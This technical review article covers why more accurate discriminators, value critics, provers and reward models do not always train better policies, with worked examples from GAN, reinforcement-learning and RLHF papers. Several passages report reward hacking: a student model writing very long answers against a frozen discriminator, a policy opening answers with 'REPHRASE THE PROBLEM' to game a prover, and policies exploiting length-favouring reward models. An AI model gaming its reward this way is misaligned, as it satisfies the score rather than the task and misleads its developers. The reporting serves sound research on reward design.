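R3GAN also scored 2.75 on a standard measure of error for generated faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Most of that gain probably came from newer network designs. In shorter trial runs, the new loss lowered the error only from 12.46 to 11.65, and the new designs then lowered it to 7.05.

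### Language models with a co-trained discriminator

The same game now trains language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", GPT-5-Chat, using only the teacher's written answers. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and the student learns by reinforcement, with the discriminator's score as its reward. Because text consists of discrete words, no gradient can pass through the discriminator to the student. The student learns only from differences between the scores of its own answers.

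Chi and colleagues varied the discriminator's size and how it was prepared. By default, the student and discriminator are the same size, and both are warmed up before adversarial training starts. GPT-4o assigned the scores, where 50 means parity with the reference answers.

| Student | Training | Chat questions | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Imitation only | 47.5 | 46.2 |
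| 3 billion | Discriminator of equal size | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3 billion | 7-billion discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 7 billion | Imitation only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 7 billion | Discriminator of equal size | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion | 14-billion discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| 7 billion | Equal size, no student warmup | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7 billion | Equal size, no discriminator warmup | 49.0 | 47.7 |

A larger discriminator removed most of the smaller student's gain over plain imitation but made almost no difference for the larger student. Skipping the student's warmup also hurt, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the discriminator telling the two models apart too easily at first. But the larger student did worst, falling below plain imitation, when the discriminator had no warmup, so a weak discriminator did more damage here than a strong one. The size comparison is also only indirect evidence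 about accuracy, because a larger discriminator is not necessarily more accurate.

Freezing the discriminator was even worse. The student began reward hacking after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas training with the co-trained discriminator stayed stable for thousands of steps.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, explain how good discrimination could leave the student with a poor learning signal. They prove that, for a given average score of the student's answers, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all those answers get the same score. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2. Two student answers scored 0 and 0 give a loss of about 0.13, while scores of 1 and −1 give about 0.18. The discriminator's objective therefore favours erasing the differences that the student needs. (Frozen reward models can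 also produce too little variation in reward.)

The student's training method divides score differences by their spread within each group of answers. A group with nearly equal scores still produces a full-sized update, but noise largely determines its direction, much as with the −log D loss. In a complete training run, Cui and colleagues found that about 8.5% of groups had a spread below 0.15 times the overall spread. Adding a term to the discriminator's loss that keeps scores apart cut this to under 2%, and the remaining low-spread groups consisted of identical answers. The added term and a change in how the student uses the scores together produced better students. But the share of low-spread groups did not grow during the original run, so the measurements do not show that an improving discriminator caused them.

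Another difficulty is that the discriminator's target changes with every update to the student. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) show in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the ideal score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability of giving it to the student's, up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose the teacher gives answers A and B with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the current student with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The ideal score gap is log 16, or 2.77. If recent versions of the student gave each answer half the time, training the discriminator on an equal mix of their answers and the current student's shrinks the gap to 2.01.

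That smaller gap is less accurate about the current student, but it reacts less to temporary swings. Ma and colleagues replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier steps, and average student scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points over the standard method. In the run they examined, the discriminator was also slightly more accurate on fresh answers, and its accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. Their result supports using a steadier discriminator but not a less accurate one.

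*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the discriminator. It collects the student's answers once, before training, then trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own original ones. This matched or beat the method with a co-trained discriminator in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained ten times faster. At least for small students and a much stronger teacher, a fixed set of answer pairs can apparently provide most of the discriminator's benefit.

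## Actor-critic learning: accurate value estimates that hinder the policy

A discriminator scores finished images or answers, but many tasks take dozens of steps before any reward arrives, and the training algorithm must then determine which steps contributed to it. To do this, actor-critic learning pairs the policy, or "actor", with a value critic, which predicts future reward from the current situation. More accurate predictions usually help the policy, but they can fail to help or do harm in at least three ways.

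### The policy gradient and the advantage

Let s be the state, meaning the situation the policy faces at some step, and a the action it takes there. The value V(s) is the average future reward if the policy carries on from s as usual. Q(s, a) is the average future reward if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the policy reaches the right answer from some half-finished solution 50% of the time, and a particular next line raises that to 70%. The advantage of that line is +0.2. The policy gradient uses advantages as weights:

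∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

This is the REINFORCE formula with a separate weight for each step instead of one reward for the whole answer.

Nobody knows the true advantages, so the training program estimates them using the value critic's prediction V̂. One estimate is the total reward that followed minus V̂(s). Errors in V̂ do not bias this estimate of the gradient, because the same prediction applies to every action in that state and ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's actions. But they do add noise. If the policy solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and V̂ is 0.5 for both, every weight is +0.5 or −0.5, and the average squared weight is 0.25. With correct predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the average squared weight falls to 0.09 and the expected gradient stays the same.

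The other common estimate uses only one observed step: r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s), where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. Using the prediction V̂(s′) in place of all later rewards is called bootstrapping. It removes the noise of later events, but errors in V̂(s′) can now bias the gradient, because s′ depends on the action. Many methods blend the two estimates. An accurate value critic reduces noise in both and bias in the second.

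### Correcting overestimation

Errors in a value critic are especially harmful when the policy favors actions the critic overrates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher estimate has an expected value of +0.5. Bootstrapping then passes this overestimate back to earlier states.

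Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that the same bias arises when a policy shifts gradually towards highly rated actions. Their method, TD3, trains two value critics and bootstraps from whichever gives the lower estimate:

target = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

TD3 also updates the policy less often than the critics and smooths the value estimates over similar actions. The table shows average scores on four simulated robots, with and without taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates.

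| Robot | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

On the first three robots, reducing overestimation made a large difference. Taking the minimum can cause underestimation instead, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider that far preferable because the policy avoids underrated actions and so does not spread the error. On HalfCheetah, however, adding only the minimum to a simpler agent lowered its score from 8,401 to 6,470, although the same change raised its Ant score from 564 to 3,819.

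### Biases that help exploration

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) show in *Maxmin Q-learning* that whether overestimation does harm depends on where it leads the agent. Their small example uses Q-learning, which has no separate policy. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for the 10% of the time when it acts at random. The agent starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, where each of eight actions gives a random reward between μ − 1 and μ + 1. The agent should go left if μ is 0.1 and right if μ is −0.1.

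Q-learning values B by the highest of its eight estimates, which is usually too high. Maxmin Q-learning keeps N estimates for each action, takes the lowest of them, and then picks the action for which this lowest estimate is highest. If the errors are spread evenly between −τ and τ, and γ is 1, the average bias for M equally good actions is

τ(1 − 2t), where t is the product of k/(k + 1/N) for k = 1, 2, …, M

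With one estimate per action, this comes to τ(M − 1)/(M + 1), or 7τ/9 for eight actions. The table uses τ = 0.3.

| Estimates per action (N) | Average bias | Apparent value of B if μ = 0.1 | Apparent value of B if μ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Q-learning) | +0.23 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 2 | +0.12 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.23 |

Going right is worth 0, so an agent with four estimates per action would choose correctly in both cases. Q-learning would wrongly go left when μ is −0.1, and an agent with eight estimates would wrongly go right when μ is 0.1. So at any one moment, the least biased estimate leads to the best choice.

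But the agent's choices also determine what it learns next. An agent that overestimates B goes there more often and corrects its estimates with the extra experience, whereas one that underestimates B stays away, so its error can persist. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, Q-learning found the best policy fastest when μ was 0.1, while Double Q-learning, an older method that tends to underestimate, settled on a worse one. When μ was −0.1, every method found the best policy, and Double Q-learning was the fastest. Maxmin Q-learning made progress towards the best policy in both cases but was never the fastest.

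This is a weak argument for inaccurate value critics. Which bias helps depends on whether the uncertain region is good or bad, and the agent doesn't know that in advance. A developer who wants more exploration can also reward it directly and keep the estimates accurate. Something similar might explain the HalfCheetah result, but Fujimoto and colleagues did not test that.

### Details that the policy should ignore

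Accurate values can also do harm if the policy and the value critic share a neural network, which used to be standard practice for agents that learn from images. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates the problem with two levels of the video game Ninja. The opening screens differ only in their backgrounds and wall colours, and the best move in both is to go right. But a trained agent takes 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 for the second. The reward for finishing is 10, so with a discount of 1% per step, the opening positions have values of about 7.9 and 6.1.

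To predict those values, the network has to tell the levels apart, for example by learning that a black background means a short level. The policy doesn't need this information, which is misleading on a new level. If the policy and the value critic share internal features, training the critic encodes such details in those features, and the policy may come to depend on them.

Raileanu and Fergus tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on the full range of levels. Their method, DAAC, gives the value critic its own network. The policy's own learning signal is too sparse and noisy for a separate policy network to learn useful visual features from it alone, so DAAC also trains that network to predict advantages, which depend less on how long a level is. A variant, IDAAC, also discourages features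 that reveal how far through a level the agent is.

The table compares these methods with PPG, which trains separate networks but still teaches the policy network to predict values. A score of 100 matches a shared network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic method.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
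| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the levels it had trained on, but DAAC and IDAAC did better on new ones, as one would expect if predicting values encourages memorization. PPG differs from DAAC in other ways, so a more direct test is a version of DAAC whose policy network predicts values instead of advantages. This version did worse than DAAC on new levels in the four games where Raileanu and Fergus tried it, even though, like DAAC, it had a separate value critic.

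They also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents with less accurate value predictions did better on new levels, but this is weaker evidence that accuracy does harm. Training on more levels makes values harder to memorize and also makes the policy more general, so it could produce the correlation by itself. DAAC's policy generalized well even though its value critic learned accurate values for the training levels. The harm therefore comes from sharing features between the policy and the value critic, and developers can avoid it without making the critic less accurate.

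### Provers that are too strong

A different problem arises when the component accurately predicts the success of some other model. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, train language models on mathematics problems by rewarding individual steps of reasoning. They call the model under training the base policy and use a second model, the prover, to score its steps. A step's score is the change in the prover's chance of finishing the problem correctly:

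A^μ(s, a) = prover's chance after the step − prover's chance before it

If a step raises the prover's chance of solving the problem from 0.2 to 0.6, its score is +0.4. A very strong prover might have a 0.99 chance both before and after the step, so the score is 0 even if the step would have helped the base policy a great deal. Both probabilities are correct, but they give the policy no learning signal, much like the outputs of a perfect discriminator in a GAN.

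One way to build a stronger prover is to let the base policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If the base policy succeeds with probability Q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. For example, the base policy might succeed 30% of the time after a good step and 10% after a bad one.

| Attempts (K) | Prover's chance after the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
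|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.344 | 0.416 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.815 | 0.182 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.034 |

The difference between the steps doubles with four attempts and almost disappears with 32. In practice, a trained verifier has to predict these chances, and a typical error of 0.05 would matter little at K = 4 but would often reverse the ranking of the steps at K = 32.

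The prover also has to favour steps that help the base policy. During training, each step's weight is the base policy's own Q plus α times the prover's score. For a small update of size η, the resulting improvement at one state is approximately

η [Var(A^π) + α Cov(A^π, A^μ)]

where A^π is the step's advantage for the base policy, and the variance and covariance are taken over the steps it might choose. The covariance is zero if the prover scores all steps equally, and negative if it tends to prefer steps that hurt the base policy. Setlur and colleagues likewise conclude that a good prover distinguishes strongly between steps without disagreeing too much with the base policy. Using the base policy as its own prover adds nothing to reinforcement learning, because A^μ then equals A^π, which the policy gradient already uses.

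They first tested provers of adjustable strength on a toy task, in which a policy had to produce a hidden sequence of symbols. The policy started at strength 5, and only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. With a prover of strength 10, the policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 rounds, while training on the final outcome alone was ineffective. With weaker or stronger provers, nearly every step scored close to 0.

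The pattern also held for real language models. In one test, a 2-billion-parameter model proposed steps, and a search program kept the most promising partial solutions. Provers with four attempts gave better results than those with two or 32. In another test, a 27-billion-parameter model did better with a 9-billion prover than with a 27-billion one. This shows that a weaker model can usefully score a stronger one, but it is less clear evidence against strong provers, because the 27-billion prover was the same model as the base policy.

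In reinforcement learning, adding the prover's scores to the reward improved test accuracy by more than 7% over rewarding final answers alone. The prover was frozen, and the policy overtook it within a few updates but kept improving afterward.

Rewarding the prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, led to reward hacking. The policy learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover can still solve the problem after this empty step, so the step might earn 0.99 if the reward is the chance of success and 0 if it is the change.

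### Value critics in language-model training

When a language model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the reward usually comes only at the end. PPO normally uses a separate value critic about as large as the policy. This avoids the shared-network problem but roughly doubles the memory, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value critic. It samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation. Every word in an answer then gets the same weight, so when a later mistake spoils the answer, the correct opening becomes less likely too.

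The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that GRPO is now widely used for reasoning models. Some researchers have returned to value critics, as in the 2025 method VAPO, which *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) credits with more accurate and stable advantage estimates. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from other kinds of reinforcement learning that group averages generally cannot replace a value critic in assigning credit to individual steps.

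Researchers may have dropped value critics partly because the usual ones are not very good. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained value critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict a frozen policy's success on mathematics problems, and the larger ones were no more accurate. They then built value critics that write out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. These were more accurate and improved with size. Given eight possible continuations of a solution, the new critics picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the usual critics and 12.5% for random guessing.

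Policies trained with the new value critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% with the usual critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Most of the gain came from two of the benchmarks, and each training round used about 2.1 times the resources of a PPO round. Still, this is direct evidence that a more accurate value critic can produce a better policy.

Shan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to estimate the policy's chances of success. GPT-5 is much better at mathematics than the policy, but without training for this task, its estimates were less accurate than those of a trained 8-billion-parameter value critic. Its mean squared error was 0.129 even when the prompt described the policy, compared with 0.051 for the critic.

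The benefit of a value critic also depends on how much data each update uses. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. They measure how closely the estimated gradient points in the true direction, where 1 is a perfect match, and approximate it as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of attempts per update, ν measures noise, and c is the best match possible with unlimited data. A value critic typically lowers ν, but bootstrapping from an imperfect one also lowers c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 attempts per update, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO 0.30. With 10,000 attempts, PPO scores 0.80 and GRPO 0.95.

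Their training runs followed this pattern. On tasks where an agent types commands into a terminal, PPO with moderate bootstrapping scored 33.8% with 128 attempts per update, compared with 29.1% for GRPO. With 2,048 attempts, the scores were 39.1% and 38.9%. On mathematics, PPO with heavy bootstrapping scored 42.4% with four attempts per update, compared with 40.3% for GRPO. With 1,024 attempts, PPO scored 46.3% and GRPO scored 48.3%.

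Wei and colleagues also varied the value critic's accuracy by giving one version the reference answer and a worked solution. At the last word of a response, this version's estimates explained 97% of the variation in reward, compared with 53% for a version without that information. But the resulting policies never differed by more than 0.9 percentage points in accuracy on validation problems, probably because the two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response. The extra accuracy came mainly towards the end, when the policy had few decisions left to make.

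## Training language models on learned rewards: accuracy is not enough

A value critic predicts a reward that someone has already defined, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Much of what people want from a chatbot, such as tact or a clear explanation, has no such definition. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the policy on the reward model's scores. More accurate reward models tend to produce better policies, but not consistently, and a policy can learn more slowly from a reward model that ranks every answer correctly than from one that makes mistakes.

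### From pairs of answers to a reward

To collect training data, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Training minimizes the average of log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) over all pairs. A pair's loss is 0.69 if both answers get the same score, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

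The usual measure of a reward model on its own is accuracy, the share of new answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 2.

Developers then freeze the reward model and train the policy on its scores, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. This KL penalty uses the KL divergence to measure how far the policy has moved.

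### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. The policies were fairly small language models, T5 in three sizes, that learned to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. All used the same architecture, and the researchers varied their accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps. Three further reward models evaluated the finished policies.

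| Quality scored | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

For every quality and every size of T5, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model, not the most accurate one. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models make the policy overfit. They also found that the reward model that produced the best policy gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one for relevance, but less varied rewards for factuality.

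The design leaves several other explanations open. The evaluators were barely more accurate than the best reward models tested, so a policy could have scored well by exploiting the evaluators' mistakes. The listed settings include only one random seed, and the researchers picked the top result from many runs. If ten reward models were equally good teachers, a model other than the most accurate one would produce the top result nine times out of ten by chance alone.

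Longer training may also change the size and spread of a reward model's scores, and either could affect the policy. Finally, the researchers interrupted training whenever the policy moved too far from its starting model, so the policy may have trained for less time with reward models that moved it away faster.

### Reward variance

A stronger argument comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt:

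Var = E[(r(x, y) − average r)²]

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn at random from the policy. Answers that the policy almost never writes have little effect on it.

If the reward model gives all the likely answers nearly the same score, changing their probabilities hardly changes the expected reward. The objective is then almost flat around the current policy, so the learning signal is weak.

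Razin and colleagues prove that the policy cannot quickly leave a flat region of the objective, because when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives are small as well as the gradient. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3), so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's scores.

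Their main theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. One ranks every pair of answers correctly, yet training the policy with it can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. But it scores one good answer far above the rest, so training the policy with it takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting policy's probability of giving that answer.

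The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. At almost any level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others, so Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a policy gives three answers with equal probability. One is bad, with a true quality of 0, and the others are good, with true qualities of 0.8 and 1. The narrow reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The wide one scores them 0.10, 0.90 and 0.80, which ranks the two good answers in the wrong order.

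The narrow model's average score is 0.51, so its variance is (0.01² + 0² + 0.01²)/3, or about 0.00007. The wide model's average is 0.60, and its variance is (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²)/3, or about 0.127. The table also shows the results of training a policy that has one adjustable number per answer, using exact gradients, a step size of 1 and no KL penalty.

| | Narrow reward model | Wide reward model |
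|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.127 |
| Steps to raise true quality from 0.60 to 0.75 | about 150 | 5 |
| True quality after unlimited training | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The policy learns 30 times faster from the wide model than from the narrow one because the wide model clearly separates the bad answer from the good ones. But the wide model's mistake eventually lowers true quality, which peaks at about 0.82 after some 20 steps and then falls towards 0.8 as the policy converges on a good answer that isn't the best one. The narrow model is better for a developer who can train for long enough.

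In this example, multiplying the narrow model's scores by 40 would remove its disadvantage, but in real training this would also amplify noise, as it does in GANs. Razin and colleagues report that rescaling did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments. They suggest it might help when combined with better gradient estimates, for instance from more samples per prompt.

### Testing the theorem on language models

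Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using several different rewards. In place of human judgment, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained five new reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, each with a different mix of answer pairs from Pythia itself and from a public dataset. They also made a compressed version of the ground truth that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. They normalized all the rewards to a common scale, so differences in variance reflect how well each reward separates Pythia's answers.

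| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

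The compressed ground truth raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, even the uncompressed ground truth did worse than one of the learned reward models. With longer training, the learned models lost their advantage, and true reward with them levelled off sooner or could fall because of reward hacking.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Its correlation with an average of the two was highest, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy partly results from the design. The direct comparison between the ground truth and its compressed version is more convincing, because the two rank all answers identically.

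Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate one policy's likely answers but give almost equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, and the reward model that gave the best training results varied from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it gained the most reward by its own scores, but not the most true reward.

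### Errors that help and errors that hurt

Two reward models with the same accuracy can also misjudge different answers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that an accurate reward can hold a policy back by correctly giving mediocre answers some credit.

In the simplest setting, the policy's score for an answer rises at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's score rises at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, almost 18 times faster. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, the variance in reward collapses, and learning stalls.

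Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. Falsely scoring the mediocre answer at −1 avoids the delay. They assume the answers are unrelated, and the delay may not occur if learning the mediocre answer also makes the best one more likely.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to write answers that satisfy two constraints. One reward gave half credit for each constraint, and the other gave credit only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at first, half credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could lead it to learn both. But in some other cases, half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

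This experiment shows that partial credit, which developers often add to speed up learning, can be a harmful error. The goal was to satisfy both constraints, so the stricter reward was the accurate one, and the result is not a case of a false reward outperforming a true one.

### What accuracy is still good for

Accuracy matters more the longer a policy trains. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. As policies trained on the smaller models, true reward first rose and then fell. It closely followed the formula

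true reward = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant a was about the same for every size of reward model, while b varied with size. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the true reward is b × d. For example, if a is 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and lets the policy move further before it gets worse.

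Reward models that were larger or trained on more data generally led to higher true reward. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link between accuracy and policy quality more directly. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each, and used each in turn as the ground truth for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of policies trained with PPO was 0.61. They call the overall link weak, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The correlation might be even lower for reward models that differ in more than the number of wrong labels.

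They also analyse the case where a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent random noise. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and about half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. Under these assumptions, true reward never falls as the score rises. The declines that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore involve other kinds of error, which can't be identified from accuracy alone.

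Accuracy is more useful in best-of-N selection, where the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This uses no gradient, so the size of the lead doesn't matter. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. With the three answers from the earlier example and N = 3, the narrow model's choices have an average true quality of 0.91 and the wide model's 0.82. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between accuracy and quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

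### Which tests predict the trained policy

Malik and colleagues found the same contrast with their benchmark, RewardBench 2, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-16 selection. When they trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models, those with very low scores produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones.

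Policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. For this reason, some of the top-scoring reward models barely helped. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy's starting model, instead of reusing the reward model itself.

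Another approach is to check why a reward model prefers an answer. Generative reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, even though its reward kept rising.

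On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59.0% of the correct verdicts from the reward model RRM-32B had unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% of those from the reward model Qwen3-14B. In one example of an unsound reason, a reward model correctly chooses a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but chooses it because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts might learn to add bullet points.

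Training a reward model only to give correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding sound reasons as well raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29.2%. Reward models trained with both rewards also produced better policies.

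The evidence that unsound reasons caused the collapse is weaker, because RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also differ in other ways. In addition, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them.

Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure. Their version does not penalize a ranking mistake if every rejected answer still scores below the policy's average, because the policy is unlikely to move towards such answers. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, this measure usually predicted gains in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

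Reward hacking may explain some of what benchmarks miss. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model with 72 billion parameters produced better chat policies than one with 7 billion, because the smaller model encouraged longer and longer answers. Benchmark scores correlated with reward model quality overall, but a higher score did not always mean a better policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate with policy quality much more strongly than those of other benchmarks, for both best-of-N and PPO.

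Developers can also increase reward variance by choosing different prompts, without changing the reward model. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for REINFORCE, the expected improvement from training on a prompt has a lower bound proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Its training method favours high-variance prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes a related practice of dropping prompts that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly.

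## Teachers, problem-setters and verifiers that supply training data

A reward model scores a policy's answers, but other components shape the training data. A teacher writes answers for a student to imitate, a problem-setter chooses what a solver practises on, and a verifier selects which of its own answers a policy learns to repeat. In some experiments, improving one of these components made the trained model worse, though the evidence is weakest for problem-setters.

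### Stronger teachers

In the simplest arrangement, a teacher model answers a set of prompts, and a student learns by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to predict the teacher's answers word by word. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had 19 openly available teachers answer the same 100,000 prompts. They fine-tuned five small students, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each teacher's answers. A student's score is its average win rate on two chat benchmarks, where a GPT model compares its answers with GPT-4's. The table averages the scores of all five students.

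| Teacher family | Smaller teacher | Students' score | Larger teacher | Students' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 11.4 | 27 billion | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 6.6 | 405 billion | 6.5 |
| Phi-3 | 7 billion | 5.1 | 14 billion | 3.7 |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion | 6.6 | 72 billion | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 9.7 | 32 billion | 9.2 |

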